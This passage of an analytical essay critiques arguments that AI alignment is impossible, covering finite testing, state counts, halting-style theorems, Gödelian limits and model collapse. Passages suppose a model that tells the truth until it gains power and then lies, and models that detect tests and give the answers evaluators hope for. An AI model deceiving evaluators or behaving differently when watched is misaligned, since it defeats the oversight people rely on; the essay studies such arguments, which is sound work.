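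| Completeness | Fast certificates for a chosen region of inputs | No guarantee outside the region, and some good systems fail |
| Soundness | Tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and benchmark scores | Some misaligned systems pass |

Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in the bottom row. A developer using these methods could still estimate how often a misaligned system passes, but as Agarwal points out, this requires knowing which systems are misaligned, and developers usually have only an approximate measure of that.

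### Finite tests and infinitely many functions

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) draws a much broader conclusion from the limits of testing. He compares two rules a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, both rules fit every observation. The date has now passed, but the argument also works with a later one.

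Stated generally, Arvan's premises are that every set of tests is finite, and that for every finite set of tests, infinitely many misaligned functions pass all of them. It follows that no set of tests can prove that a model has learned an aligned function. Arvan goes further and concludes that researchers can never reliably align these models, and that safety testing gives at best an illusion of success.

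The number of functions may be finite. Arvan describes the possible prompts as uncountable, but a prompt is a finite string of characters, and a model with a maximum prompt length and finite precision can compute only finitely many functions. This doesn't make testing much easier, because there are about $10^{241}$ prompts of 100 characters.

A more important reply is that the same reasoning applies to all induction. *trans humeanism the problem of induction revisited*, a short essay on alignment, gives the textbook example of someone who sees only white swans in a park and concludes that all swans are white. No number of white swans proves this, as David Hume argued about such inferences. Likewise, every measurement of gravity so far is compatible with gravity failing next year. People still build bridges and board aircraft, because evidence can make a conclusion very probable without proving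 it. If the lack of proof made alignment impossible, it would also make reliable bridges impossible.

To reach the stronger conclusion, someone might add that misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones, so a model has almost certainly learned a misaligned one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because very few of the possible arrangements function. Counting is enough only if every possibility is equally likely, and neither evolution nor training picks at random. If there are infinitely many functions, they can't all be equally likely anyway, because their probabilities must add up to 1. One function could have a probability of 99% while infinitely many others share the remaining 1%.

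Arvan does have an argument that doesn't apply to bridges, which is that language models can sometimes detect that researchers are testing them and may then give the answers the researchers hope for. This is a good reason to distrust some tests. But it is an empirical claim about particular models, which researchers can investigate, and it does not follow from the number of functions. Researchers can also examine how a system works. For a simple program, they can read the code to see whether it ever uses a clock, and so whether it could change its behaviour on a set date. Nobody can yet read a large language model that thoroughly, but the premise that all evidence comes from a finite sample of behaviour isn't a law of mathematics.

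### What "not solvable" means in Großmann's paper

Großmann's claim is narrower than the paper's title, which also sounds like a claim that alignment is impossible. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment conditions. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, such as when an agent can take only actions from an approved list.

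The claim covers both building and certifying aligned systems, and the evidence for these differs. For certifying, Großmann relies on theorems, including those of Agarwal and Yao, and describes them as worst-case results that leave some restricted systems easy to verify. For building, the evidence is largely that current training methods optimise imperfect stand-ins for what people want and rely on finite feedback. This counts against known methods but doesn't show that every possible method fails, so the argument about building isn't an impossibility argument in the strict sense.

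Großmann anticipates the reply that nearly perfect alignment would be good enough, and answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about a hundred times a day if people use it a billion times a day. A single failure might also spread, for example if the system can copy itself, and competition might favour systems that drift away from their original behaviour. These are serious concerns, but whether a hundred failures a day is tolerable depends on whether a failure is a rude reply or an attack on a power grid. These arguments also change the claim from zero error being impossible to a failure rate below some threshold being impossible, and failure rates are something to measure. To support the new claim, an author would need to show that no method can push the rate below the threshold, which theorems about certification don't show.

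### What a computer-checked proof settles

Authors can now check their proofs with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof of an impossibility theorem, readers can stop worrying about the derivation, but they still have to judge the premise match, the degree to which the theorem's assumptions are true of the real system.

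*The hard problem of hard alignment* shows how an argument could pass a formal check and still rest on a false premise. A proof assistant would accept a careful version of the step from the halting problem to the claim that no procedure can judge every language model. It would reject the step from that claim to the impossibility of prevention. But if the author added the missing premise, that anyone who can build one safe model can judge all models, the proof assistant would accept the whole argument. It cannot detect that the temperature-reporting model makes this premise false.

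Definitions deserve as much attention as assumptions. A formal proof might define an AI system as a program with unlimited memory, or define alignment as approval by a particular judge function. Proofs that a system is safe need the same scrutiny. Agarwal stresses that such a proof is useful only if the network in the proof is the one that people deploy and the formal requirement captures what they need. Großmann similarly points out that the guarantees of Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, depend on the world model being accurate.

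A reader should also check that the assumptions can all be true together. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, and a proof assistant will accept the derivation. For example, if an author assumes that one system is both finite and a universal computer, the theorem doesn't apply to any system. The simplest test is to look for one example, however artificial, that satisfies every assumption.

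### A premise list to copy

The middle column of this list applies to any impossibility argument. The right-hand column shows it filled in for the 2023 essay.

| Item | What to write down | *The hard problem of hard alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build, verify or keep aligned | Verify |
| Systems | Every system of which kind, or which particular one | Every language model |
| Inputs | Every possible input, or which range | Every input |
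| Error | None, or at most what rate | None |
| Alignment | "A system counts as aligned when ..." | It never outputs a sentence advocating violence |
| Methods ruled out | Every method, every algorithm, or only those that observe outputs | Every algorithm |
| Theorem | Its name and its own assumptions | The halting problem, for programs with unlimited memory |
| Premises about real systems | One per line, each with its "every" or "some" | For every program, some language model can simulate it |
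| Support | For each premise: proved, measured or assumed | Earlier papers, for language models with added memory |
| Quantities | Each number with its unit, and how many uses it covers | None |
| Boldest conclusion | The strongest sentence in the title, abstract or ending | Nobody can prevent language models from advocating violence |
| Missing premise | What would have to be true to get from the theorem to that sentence | Anyone who can build one safe model can judge every model |
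| Counterexample | The simplest system that makes a premise or the conclusion false | A model that only reports the temperature |

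## Checking the premise that the system has finitely many states

Every computer people can build has limited memory, so the premise that an AI system has finitely many states is easy to accept. Its consequences are less clear. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not apply directly, since both require unlimited memory. Some authors use finiteness to argue that nobody can verify an AI system in practice, while others use it to argue that an aligned superintelligence must be possible.

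### What a finite memory implies

A machine with m = 4 bits of memory has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 states, which we can number from 0 to 15. Suppose that at each step it squares its number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 2, 5, 10 and back to 5, then keeps alternating between 5 and 10. Five steps are therefore enough to show that it will never reach 7. Any 4-bit machine left alone must start repeating itself within 16 steps.

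A machine that receives input may never settle into a loop, but we can still find out whether any sequence of inputs could take it to 7. With one bit of input per step, each state leads to at most two others, so a checker can draw all 32 arrows between states and follow them from the starting point. Random choices can be drawn the same way as inputs. So a system must repeat itself only if it is closed, meaning it receives nothing from outside, but questions about it are decidable as long as its memory is finite.

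However, going through all the states can take far too long. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, a 60-bit machine could go through all its states in about a second. A 100-bit machine would need 40,000 years. With m = 300 bits, enough memory for 37 characters of text, a machine has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, and the run would take about 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> years.

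These figures are for exhaustive search, and some questions can be answered much faster. A 300-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step will never hold an odd number, and we can prove this in one line without visiting any states. The number of states is an upper limit on the work, and an author who uses it as a lower limit has to show that no shortcut exists.

### When different situations look the same

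Bounded-state arguments also use finiteness to show that some different situations must leave the machine in the same state. This is true, but it matters only if those situations require different responses.

Suppose a program checks whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, and so has to remember how many brackets are open. A 4-bit counter can hold the numbers 0 to 15. At 16 it returns to 0, so a text with 16 unclosed brackets passes the check. No other 4-bit design can avoid the problem, because 17 different counts don't fit into 16 states. With a 300-bit counter, the first such mistake comes at about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> unclosed brackets, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The bounded-state argument is valid for both counters, but only the 4-bit counter can make this mistake in practice.

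Some tasks need very little memory however many situations there are. One bit is enough to record whether a number is odd or even, although there are infinitely many numbers. In general, according to Pérez-Acle, sorting cases into groups and judging each group as a whole gives exact results if and only if no group contains both a permitted and a forbidden case. The features used to form the groups also matter. A list of tests of the form "is the number at least k?" can never separate odd from even numbers, however long the list, but a single test of the last binary digit can. To complete a bounded-state argument, an author therefore has to identify two situations that the machine cannot distinguish but that require different responses, and show that both can occur.

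### A language model as a finite machine

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of one million tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. The number of possible full contexts is

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

Shorter contexts add only about 0.001% to this number. The context takes about 16.6 million bits to store, or 2 megabytes, so the model is comparable to a machine with m = 16.6 million.

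Suppose the model always picks the most likely next token, so the context fully determines what it will write, and suppose it has to stop when the context is full. A checker can then find out whether one particular prompt leads to a forbidden sentence by running the model for at most a million tokens, which takes less than three hours at 100 tokens a second. Finding out by the same method whether any prompt at all leads to a forbidden sentence would take about 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> runs for the same finite machine.

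A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a task hard. Gyges gives the example of phone autocorrect, which works because it doesn't check every possible correction after each key press. But autocorrect makes mistakes, so it is weak evidence about guarantees. A better example is the checker in Agarwal's experiment, which certified a region containing infinitely many inputs in a single calculation. Nobody has a method like this for large language models and complicated requirements, but the figure of 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> doesn't rule one out.

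### What an always-correct checker costs

To show that shortcuts sometimes fail, an author needs an argument that covers every possible checker. Pérez-Acle gives one for a gatekeeper that must decide, without error, whether a program will perform a forbidden operation. If the question is only whether the program will do so within T steps, running it for T steps always gives the answer. Reading the code instead might save time, but for any checker the gatekeeper uses, someone can adapt Turing's construction to write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden".

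If T is 1,000 and the checker returns a verdict after 400 steps, the program has about 600 steps left to do the opposite, so the verdict is wrong. If the checker takes all 1,000 steps, the program runs out of time before it can act, so the verdict "permitted" is correct. A checker that is always right must therefore use nearly the whole time limit on this program. Running one program inside another usually slows the inner one by some constant factor c, so the bound is closer to T/c.

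Corollary 4.1 in Pérez-Acle's paper extends this to finite machines. A program with m bits of memory repeats itself within 2<sup>m</sup> steps, so asking whether it will ever do something is the same as asking whether it will do it within 2<sup>m</sup> steps. The program that defeats a fast checker at this time limit is short, because it contains little more than a copy of the checker and the number 2<sup>m</sup>, which takes about m bits. So any checker that always answers the time-limited question correctly needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some program whose code grows only in proportion to m.

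The corollary also gives a lower bound on the checker's memory. The defeating program needs enough memory to run the checker, plus a fixed amount for everything else. If the total were m bits or less, the program would be one that the checker has to judge correctly, and the checker would get it wrong. Pérez-Acle sums this up by saying that a checker can't be smaller than the programs it judges. Strictly, the proof gives a minimum of m bits minus a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code.

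This memory requirement is easy to meet. A checker can use m bits to hold the program's current state and about m more to count steps up to 2<sup>m</sup>, so slightly more than two gigabytes is enough for a one-gigabyte program. The real obstacle is the time needed to run up to 2<sup>m</sup> steps.

The time bound is limited because the defeating program, though its code is short, may use far more than m bits of memory to run the checker. The corollary therefore leaves open whether some checker could be fast on every program that stays within m bits of memory. Proving that no such checker exists would show that P, the class of problems with fast solutions, is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems that need only modest memory. Pérez-Acle does not prove this, and Gumbau Mezquita treats the question as unsettled.

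### What the bound means in practice

The corollary concerns the worst case for a checker that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. It doesn't give an average running time, and random programs rarely caused such trouble in Pérez-Acle's simulations. Operators can also drop the requirement that a gatekeeper judge every program in advance.

One way to do this is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This takes about as long as running the program normally, and nobody has to predict the operation. Pérez-Acle shows that, in the worst case, an advance check that is always correct can be faster than the sandbox by at most a constant factor.

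Another way is to reject some safe programs. Linux does this with small extensions to its core. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle's general condition is that the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must reject. If a firm needs only programs that fill in one of twenty approved templates, the gatekeeper can check that a program fits a template without solving the general problem.

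The corollary is about verifying programs, so applying it to a trained model requires further premises. The proof uses a precisely specified forbidden operation, but many harms have no agreed definition. The system must also be able to run the checker used on it and act on the result. A network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token can't run a checker that needs more than that within a single token, although it might be able to over many tokens. An AI agent that writes and runs code could do so much more easily, and this is the setting Pérez-Acle has in mind. Even then, the theorem proves only that for each checker, there is a program that defeats it. An attacker who can't see the checker's code may be unable to write that program.

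### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a check that covers one finite machine cannot be extended to cover all finite machines. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the cables that connect them. For any one structure, we can check a statement like "every computer has a cable to some other computer" by going through the objects. Some statements hold in every finite structure. For example, in any finite group of people who all have different heights, one person is the tallest. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of this kind, even with unlimited time.

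The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a complete run, including a grid of times and memory cells, the starting position, the rules for each step and a final step at which the program halts. A finite structure can satisfy this statement if and only if the program halts, because a run that never ends doesn't fit on a finite grid. If the program never halts, the statement's negation is therefore true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would thus confirm, for each program that runs forever, that it never halts, and we have already seen that no algorithm can do this.

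Each machine in this argument is finite, but the machines have no common size limit. We can check machines of size 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. This search will eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed structure and claims only that it is undecidable for all structures together.

Someone who deploys one model on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita demands one because the guarantee has to cover whatever finite configuration a self-modifying system turns itself into next. But a program that rewrites itself within a fixed memory is a single finite machine. Its code occupies some of the m bits, and each rewrite is a step between the 2<sup>m</sup> states. The argument works only if the system can keep adding memory without limit. Any limit, even 10<sup>30</sup>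 bits, makes the question decidable again, though exhaustive search would take an absurd amount of computation.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that the system could also stop after every change and wait for a new verdict, which is decidable because each check concerns one structure. Stopping causes delay, and the check itself may be extremely slow.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a universal method. People can still prove particular statements for machines of every size, and often do. For example, a proof that a sorting program puts every list in order covers lists of any length, and it is far shorter than a test of every possible list of 50 numbers. A guarantee for all sizes can therefore be easier to obtain than an exhaustive check of a single size.

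Gumbau Mezquita also argues, using chess as an example, that checking a fixed structure can be intractable. Chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, so in principle a computer could work backwards from the final positions and find the right move in each. At 10<sup>18</sup> positions a second, this would take about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> years. But results in complexity theory describe how the work grows as the board gets larger, so they don't settle how hard the ordinary 8-by-8 board is. Programmers have computed exact results for every position with up to seven pieces.

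The formal version of the claim is also slightly too strong. It is that, if P and PSPACE differ, some requirements have no checking procedure faster than exponential time. That assumption would rule out procedures whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>3</sup>, but would still allow a running time such as n<sup>log n</sup>, which eventually grows faster than any fixed power and more slowly than 2<sup>n</sup>.

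### The same premise used to prove that alignment is possible

Finiteness has also led people to the opposite conclusion. In 2024 a participant in an online forum offered a nonconstructive proof, one that shows that something exists without producing it, that an aligned superintelligence is possible. In outline:

1. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, so an AI system can face only finitely many situations.
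2. Some group of human advisers could bring about a good outcome by responding suitably to each situation.
3. Their responses form a finite table, with one row for each situation.
4. A finite circuit can implement any finite table.
5. Therefore some AI system would bring about the same good outcome.

Much depends on what counts as aligned. A related argument, *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI*, offers two definitions. Under the weaker one, an AI system is aligned if it produces the same outcome as continuing with the current system of human government, so a system that started every war human governments would have started could still count as aligned. Under the stronger one, it has to do as well as the best possible human team of up to 10 billion people, by some chosen measure of value.

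One reply to the forum proof is that a table can exist in mathematics without fitting into the world. If the world has N possible states, there are 2<sup>N</sup> tables that assign a yes or a no to each state. For N = 16, that is 65,536 tables. If each state of the world contains at most one such table, at least 65,520 can never exist physically. Step 4 therefore fails as a claim about machines that someone could build. The proof's author answered that the claim was only that the function exists, but a function that no machine can compute would not be an AI system.

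This reply doesn't refute the conclusion. The advisers are physical, and by assumption they would give the responses in the table, so at least one arrangement of matter produces those responses without storing every row. A computer could plausibly do the same, but that is a claim about what computers can imitate, and it doesn't follow from the number of states. A real computer also takes time and gives off heat, while the table in the proof answers instantly and has no side effects.

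A more serious objection is that nothing in the five steps makes the "superintelligence" more capable than the advisers it copies. The proof deals with this by counting any computation that achieves the best possible outcome as superintelligent. But people who doubt that superintelligence can be safe usually mean a machine far more capable than any human, so calling something else a superintelligence does not address their doubt.

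Even a sound proof that the table exists would not show how to find or recognise it. Pérez-Acle gives an exact example. Only finitely many programs have code at most k bits long, even with no limit on the memory they use, so for every k there is a complete and correct table of which ones are safe. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every k. If one could, we could decide whether any program is safe by producing the table for its length and looking it up, which would solve the halting problem.

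### Which boundary, which memory, which quantifier

When an argument assumes that a system has finitely many states, the reader should first ask where the author draws the system's boundary. For the law firm's email assistant, the boundary could include only the model and its context, or also the mailbox and any files where the assistant keeps notes. If the assistant can read its notes later, they are part of its memory, and a count of states that leaves them out is too small. If the boundary also includes the firm's clients, no one can inspect the whole system.

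It also matters which memory the author has counted. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of parameters, about a million times as many bits as its context holds. When people are only using the model, its parameters are fixed, so they determine how it moves from one state to the next but do not add to the number of states. Training changes the parameters, so they have to be counted then. "Finite" may also refer to something other than memory, such as program length. Pérez-Acle's tables show that limiting the length of programs does not make their behaviour decidable, while limiting their memory or running time does.

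Finally, the reader should check which systems and inputs the conclusion covers.

| The claim covers | What finiteness provides | Cost of exhaustive checking |
|---|---|---|
| One model and one prompt, up to a million tokens | A definite answer | One run, under three hours at 100 tokens a second |
| One model and every prompt | A definite answer in principle | About 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> runs |
| Every program with m bits of memory, left alone | One method that works for all of them | Up to 2<sup>m</sup> steps per program |
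| Every finite machine, with no limit on size | No single method for every requirement | No finite amount of checking is enough |

The claim "This assistant will never leak a file, whatever anyone writes to it" belongs in the second row, so the only possible objection to verifying it is that doing so would take too much computation. "No algorithm can verify AI" seems to belong in the last row. But if the argument for it is that a particular model has too many states to check, that shows only that exhaustive search is too slow for that model.

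## Checking the premise that a trained model is a closed system

Some impossibility arguments assume that a trained model is a closed system, with no new data, tools, feedback or retraining after a stated moment. Buono relies on this premise to treat a model as a fixed list of rules, which then cannot derive a certain theorem about its own limits. Others combine it with the data processing inequality to argue that a model cannot improve by training on its own output. Real systems receive many inputs after training, so a reader has to check what they are and whether they affect the conclusion.

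### A language model as a list of rules

Buono starts from what the paper calls finite syntactic systems. Such a system has a finite set of starting expressions and a finite set of rules for rewriting them. For example, the rule "0 + x → x" turns 0 + 5 into 5. To fit a language model into this definition, Buono fixes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and has it always add the token it rates most probable. Each context then has exactly one rule. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the rule is:

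"The capital of France is" → "The capital of France is Paris"

The same context with one extra comma has its own rule. Contexts have a maximum length, so the list of rules is finite. Buono acknowledges that the list works like a lookup table, whereas the rule for adding 0 covers infinitely many cases.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A language model with fixed weights is a finite syntactic system.
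2. Suppose such a system is coherent, meaning that it never derives both a statement and its negation. Suppose it is also expressive enough to encode statements about its own rules and derivations.
3. Then, by a diagonal argument similar to Gödel's, there is a statement G about the system's limits that it can neither derive nor refute.
4. Therefore an AI system cannot originate at least one theorem about its own limits.

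The first step is acceptable for a model that nobody is updating. The conclusion is about what a system can derive, so even if it is true, it does not rule out building a system that acts as intended.

### Whether a real model meets the conditions

In an appendix on language models, Buono accepts that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, and therefore claims coherence only within a single run. Even this is doubtful, because always choosing the most probable token guarantees that the same prompt produces the same text, but not that the text is coherent. It may still contain contradictory statements, such as that a door is open and, two paragraphs later, that it is not.

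Restricting the claim to a single run also makes it much less interesting. The "system" is now one prompt and one answer, and it derives almost nothing. A run that answers a question about the weather doesn't derive that 7 is a prime number, but the same model will derive it if someone asks.

The appendix also concedes that practical models are probably not expressive enough for the main theorem to apply to them directly. In fact, a model defined as a finite lookup table cannot be expressive enough. The diagonal argument needs a system that derives the correct results of certain calculations for every whole number, which means infinitely many statements, and such a table produces only finitely many texts.

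Yet the appendix ends by calling the result a direct corollary for any language model with finite parameters, finite precision and a finite context. Those properties establish only the first step of the argument.

Elsewhere Buono extends the limit to every finite system, whatever its expressive power. The proof assumes that a finite system cannot contain a representation of itself, because that representation would have to contain another one, and so on forever. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a finite program that recovers its own source code and simulates running it. The program avoids the infinite regress by storing a description once and rebuilding the full code from it when needed. Zhang and colleagues find only partial abilities of this kind in current language models, but their construction shows that finiteness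 doesn't rule out self-representation.

### Attaching a verifier

Buono responds to the problem of expressiveness by attaching a verifier to the model, such as the core of the proof assistant Lean. The pair may be expressive enough even if the model alone is not, but only because of the verifier. Lean's logic has statements it can neither prove nor refute, with or without a language model attached, so the theorem about the pair gives no new information about the model.

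The pair must also be coherent. Buono argues that two coherent systems remain coherent together if the interface between them adds no contradictions. But they could still contradict each other, since one might derive that a door is open and the other that it is closed. A real pipeline avoids this problem because the model proposes proofs and the verifier rejects the bad ones. The pipeline doesn't merge their conclusions, so the pair can certify only true statements even if the model often contradicts itself.

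The paper also warns that some dangerous programs will pass a formal verifier because of its blind spots. But incompleteness makes a sound verifier reject some safe programs, because it certifies only programs it can prove safe. A dangerous program passes only if the verifier is unsound or the specification leaves out the danger, and neither follows from the theorem.

### Retraining

Developers can retrain a model that has a known limit. Buono answers that every update produces a new system with a new G, and that this sequence never ends. This is correct for systems that meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows only that each system has some statement it cannot derive. It does not show that there is a statement that no system in the sequence can derive, and Buono accepts that the next system may derive the previous one's G.

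Engineers would also need to know whether G, the statement left over at each stage, matters to them. For the law firm's email assistant, G might concern leaks of client files, or it might be arithmetic that nobody will ever need. The proof shows that G exists but gives no reason to expect that it concerns leaks.

Retraining usually brings in new data as well. Buono suggests that a system might overcome its limit if people gave it outside information, for example from a verifier that can observe what the system cannot. So even in Buono's account, the limit applies to a snapshot of a model, and developers can use what they learn about one snapshot to build the next.

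### Writing a theorem out and originating it

Buono distinguishes originating a theorem G from understanding it. A system originates G if it produces G when neither G nor equivalent information was in its input. A system that received G from outside may check and apply it, but this does not count as originating it. Language models readily write about their own limitations, but Buono attributes these statements to the people who supplied the idea, and so does not treat them as refuting the claim.

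This conflicts with the paper's own definition of a derivation. A system derives whatever its rules produce from a starting expression, and here the rules are the model's next-token choices. A model that writes G in answer to a prompt that doesn't contain it has therefore derived G. Yet Buono allows that a system might compose an entire paper on the theorem "as an exercise in text generation" without originating the theorem. If so, no text that a model produces could count against the claim.

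Counting the training data as input would make a test possible. An experimenter could remove everything about incompleteness theorems from the data, then give the trained model a description of a formal system. If the model proved an incompleteness theorem for that system, and a proof checker accepted the proof, this would be strong evidence that models can originate theorems of this kind. A defender of the impossibility argument could still reply that equivalent information remained in the data, or that the model never met the conditions of the argument's theorem. To make the claim testable, the defender would have to settle both points before the experiment. The standard should also be one that people can meet, since Gödel had studied logic before he proved his theorem.

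Systems that clearly meet the conditions can prove a good deal about their own limits. For example, the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove that if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own Gödel sentence. This result remains conditional because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

Buono also argues that the theorem is irrefutable, because a coherent system that denied it would contradict a guaranteed truth. This argument assumes that the theorem is true. It also doesn't show that language models meet the theorem's conditions, which is the point in doubt.

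### What the data processing inequality limits

For information to limit a model, we need to specify what the information is about. Let X be some fact about the world, D the training data, Z the trained model and Y its output:

$$X \to D \to Z \to Y.$$

The arrows express the closed premise. The model depends on the world only through the data, so once we know D, knowing Z tells us nothing more about X. In symbols, I(X;Z|D) = 0. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the inequality by adding up the information in D and Z together in two ways, starting with Z on the left and with D on the right:

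$$I(X;Z) + I(X;D\mid Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z\mid D).$$

The term I(X;Z|D) is zero, and I(X;D|Z) cannot be negative, so

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

The same reasoning gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) for the output. If developers train the next model only on Y, that model cannot have more information about X than the previous one. Random choices during training or text generation don't change this, because they are independent of X.

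Now suppose that training also uses an outside signal S, such as a measurement. The bound becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D).$$

The last term is the information that S carries about X beyond what the data already contain.

For example, suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. Locating it takes 3 bits, and the data provide 1 bit by showing only that it is in one of the first four. A model can write a million sentences about those four boxes and train on all of them, but it will still have at most 1 bit about the key's location. If someone then opens box 1 and reports what is inside, the bound rises to 1.81 bits, because the key is there with probability 1/4 and the observation carries 0.81 bits on average. Opening box 7 would add nothing, because the data already rule it out. Opening boxes 1, 2 and 3 always locates the key, since it must be in box 4 if all three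 are empty, so these three observations raise the bound to the full 3 bits.

### The argument that self-improvement must stall

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) applies this inequality to a model that trains on both real data and its own output. In the original version, from January 2026, Zenil argues that as the share of real data falls to zero, the model cannot gain information about the true data distribution, and its errors build up. Zenil concludes that artificial general intelligence is not near without symbolic model synthesis, which searches for programs, equations or causal models that could have generated the data.

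The mathematics needs a small correction. Zenil writes the inequality for the information the model contains about the true distribution, P, but the paper defines P as a single fixed distribution. There is therefore no uncertainty about P, and both sides of the inequality are zero. The inequality becomes meaningful if P is one of several possibilities, like the location of the key.

The amount of real data can also grow while its share of the training set falls. For example, if real data makes up 1% of a million examples in one round and 0.1% of a billion in a later one, the number of real examples rises from 10,000 to a million. The proof that the model drifts assumes that random errors are typically the same size in every round, which may not be true if the training set grows.

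The most serious problem is the proposed remedy, which Zenil describes as "escaping the data-processing inequality that binds standard statistical learning". But searching for an equation behind the data is also a way of processing the data. In the derivation above, Z can be a neural network, an equation or anything else computed from D. If designers use further knowledge about the world to choose the search method, that knowledge is an additional input, which they could also use to train a neural network. In a later version of the paper, Zenil drops this exemption and states that symbolic methods are not exceptions to the conservation of information.

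### Missing information and unused information

The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so learning the factors adds zero bits for someone who already knows the number. Finding them still takes work, and a person who has done it can answer questions that they couldn't answer before. Mutual information doesn't measure this work, so a system can become much better at using its information without gaining any.

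Self-play is the best-known example. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. The rules determine which moves are best, so in principle the program needed no further observations. Whether it was closed depends on where we draw the boundary. The neural network alone received outside information, because a separate program applied the rules and scored the games. The network and that program together formed a closed system, and it improved enormously at chess.

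Zenil accepts this case because a game's rules provide a perfect check, but argues that no such verifier exists for open-ended language, reasoning or physical reality. However, the exception extends beyond games to work that can be checked with compilers, test suites and proof checkers. These checks are useful, although a test suite can miss errors. No program can check in this way whether a letter will comfort a grieving client.

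Li and colleagues classify verifiers as external signals and hold that synthetic data improve a model only when such a signal adds information about the task. Whether a proof checker adds information again depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If D includes the axioms and rules of inference, then D already determines whether a proof is valid, so I(X;S|D) is zero. Their criterion is correct for information about the world, but a model's performance can improve without new information of that kind.

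In the later version of the paper, Zenil tests how much a predictor can gain from more computation on the same data. The experiment used 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones. For each of 48 target rules, the predictors saw the first 16 digits and predicted the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those 16 digits got 54% right. A method that searched a list of candidate rules and averaged over those that fit the 16 digits got 75% right. The digits stayed the same as the search grew, so the improvement came from using them better.

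But the list of candidates included the rules that had generated the sequences, so the experimenter had supplied a lot of information that the neural network did not receive. Favouring the fitting rules with short descriptions got 65% right, and giving all fitting rules equal weight did better on average. The experiment supports searching among explicit rules, but it is weak evidence for preferring simple ones.

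Language models can also have information they don't use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a few examples can bring out strong reasoning already present in a pretrained model. It also describes a method for a model to improve its own pretraining by generating text from existing data, without a stronger model as teacher. Neither result conflicts with the inequality, because the first round of training may not have extracted everything useful from the data.

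### Training on a model's own output

The usual problem with closed training is that rare things disappear. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times and reweight it to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never produce one, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. If we keep repeating this, only one face will eventually remain.

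Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that something similar, known as model collapse, happens when generative models train repeatedly on their own output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which rare events disappear, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a proof that collapse is inevitable in a simple case, where the original data follow a bell curve and synthetic samples completely replace the real data. After T generations, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

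$$1 - e^{-T^2 d/(128\pi n)},$$

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is only 0.0025 after 10 generations and 0.22 after 100. Actual collapse may be faster, but a proof that it is inevitable doesn't by itself show that it is imminent.

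Developers can also keep their real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse does not occur if real data accumulate alongside synthetic data, a result that *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses to support its own training method. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a tiny fraction of synthetic data caused collapse. The findings are compatible because "collapse" has different meanings. Dohmatob and colleagues use the word to mean that more data no longer improve the model, which can happen even if the model doesn't keep getting worse.

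Keeping the original data stops the inequality's bound from falling from one generation to the next, but raising the bound requires new observations.

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a learner whose examples keep including its own past output. They prove that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can protect the learner in some settings and fail in others. Another approach is to check generated samples before training on them. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) examines whether, in the simple setting of linear regression, such checks can make self-generated samples useful without additional real answers.

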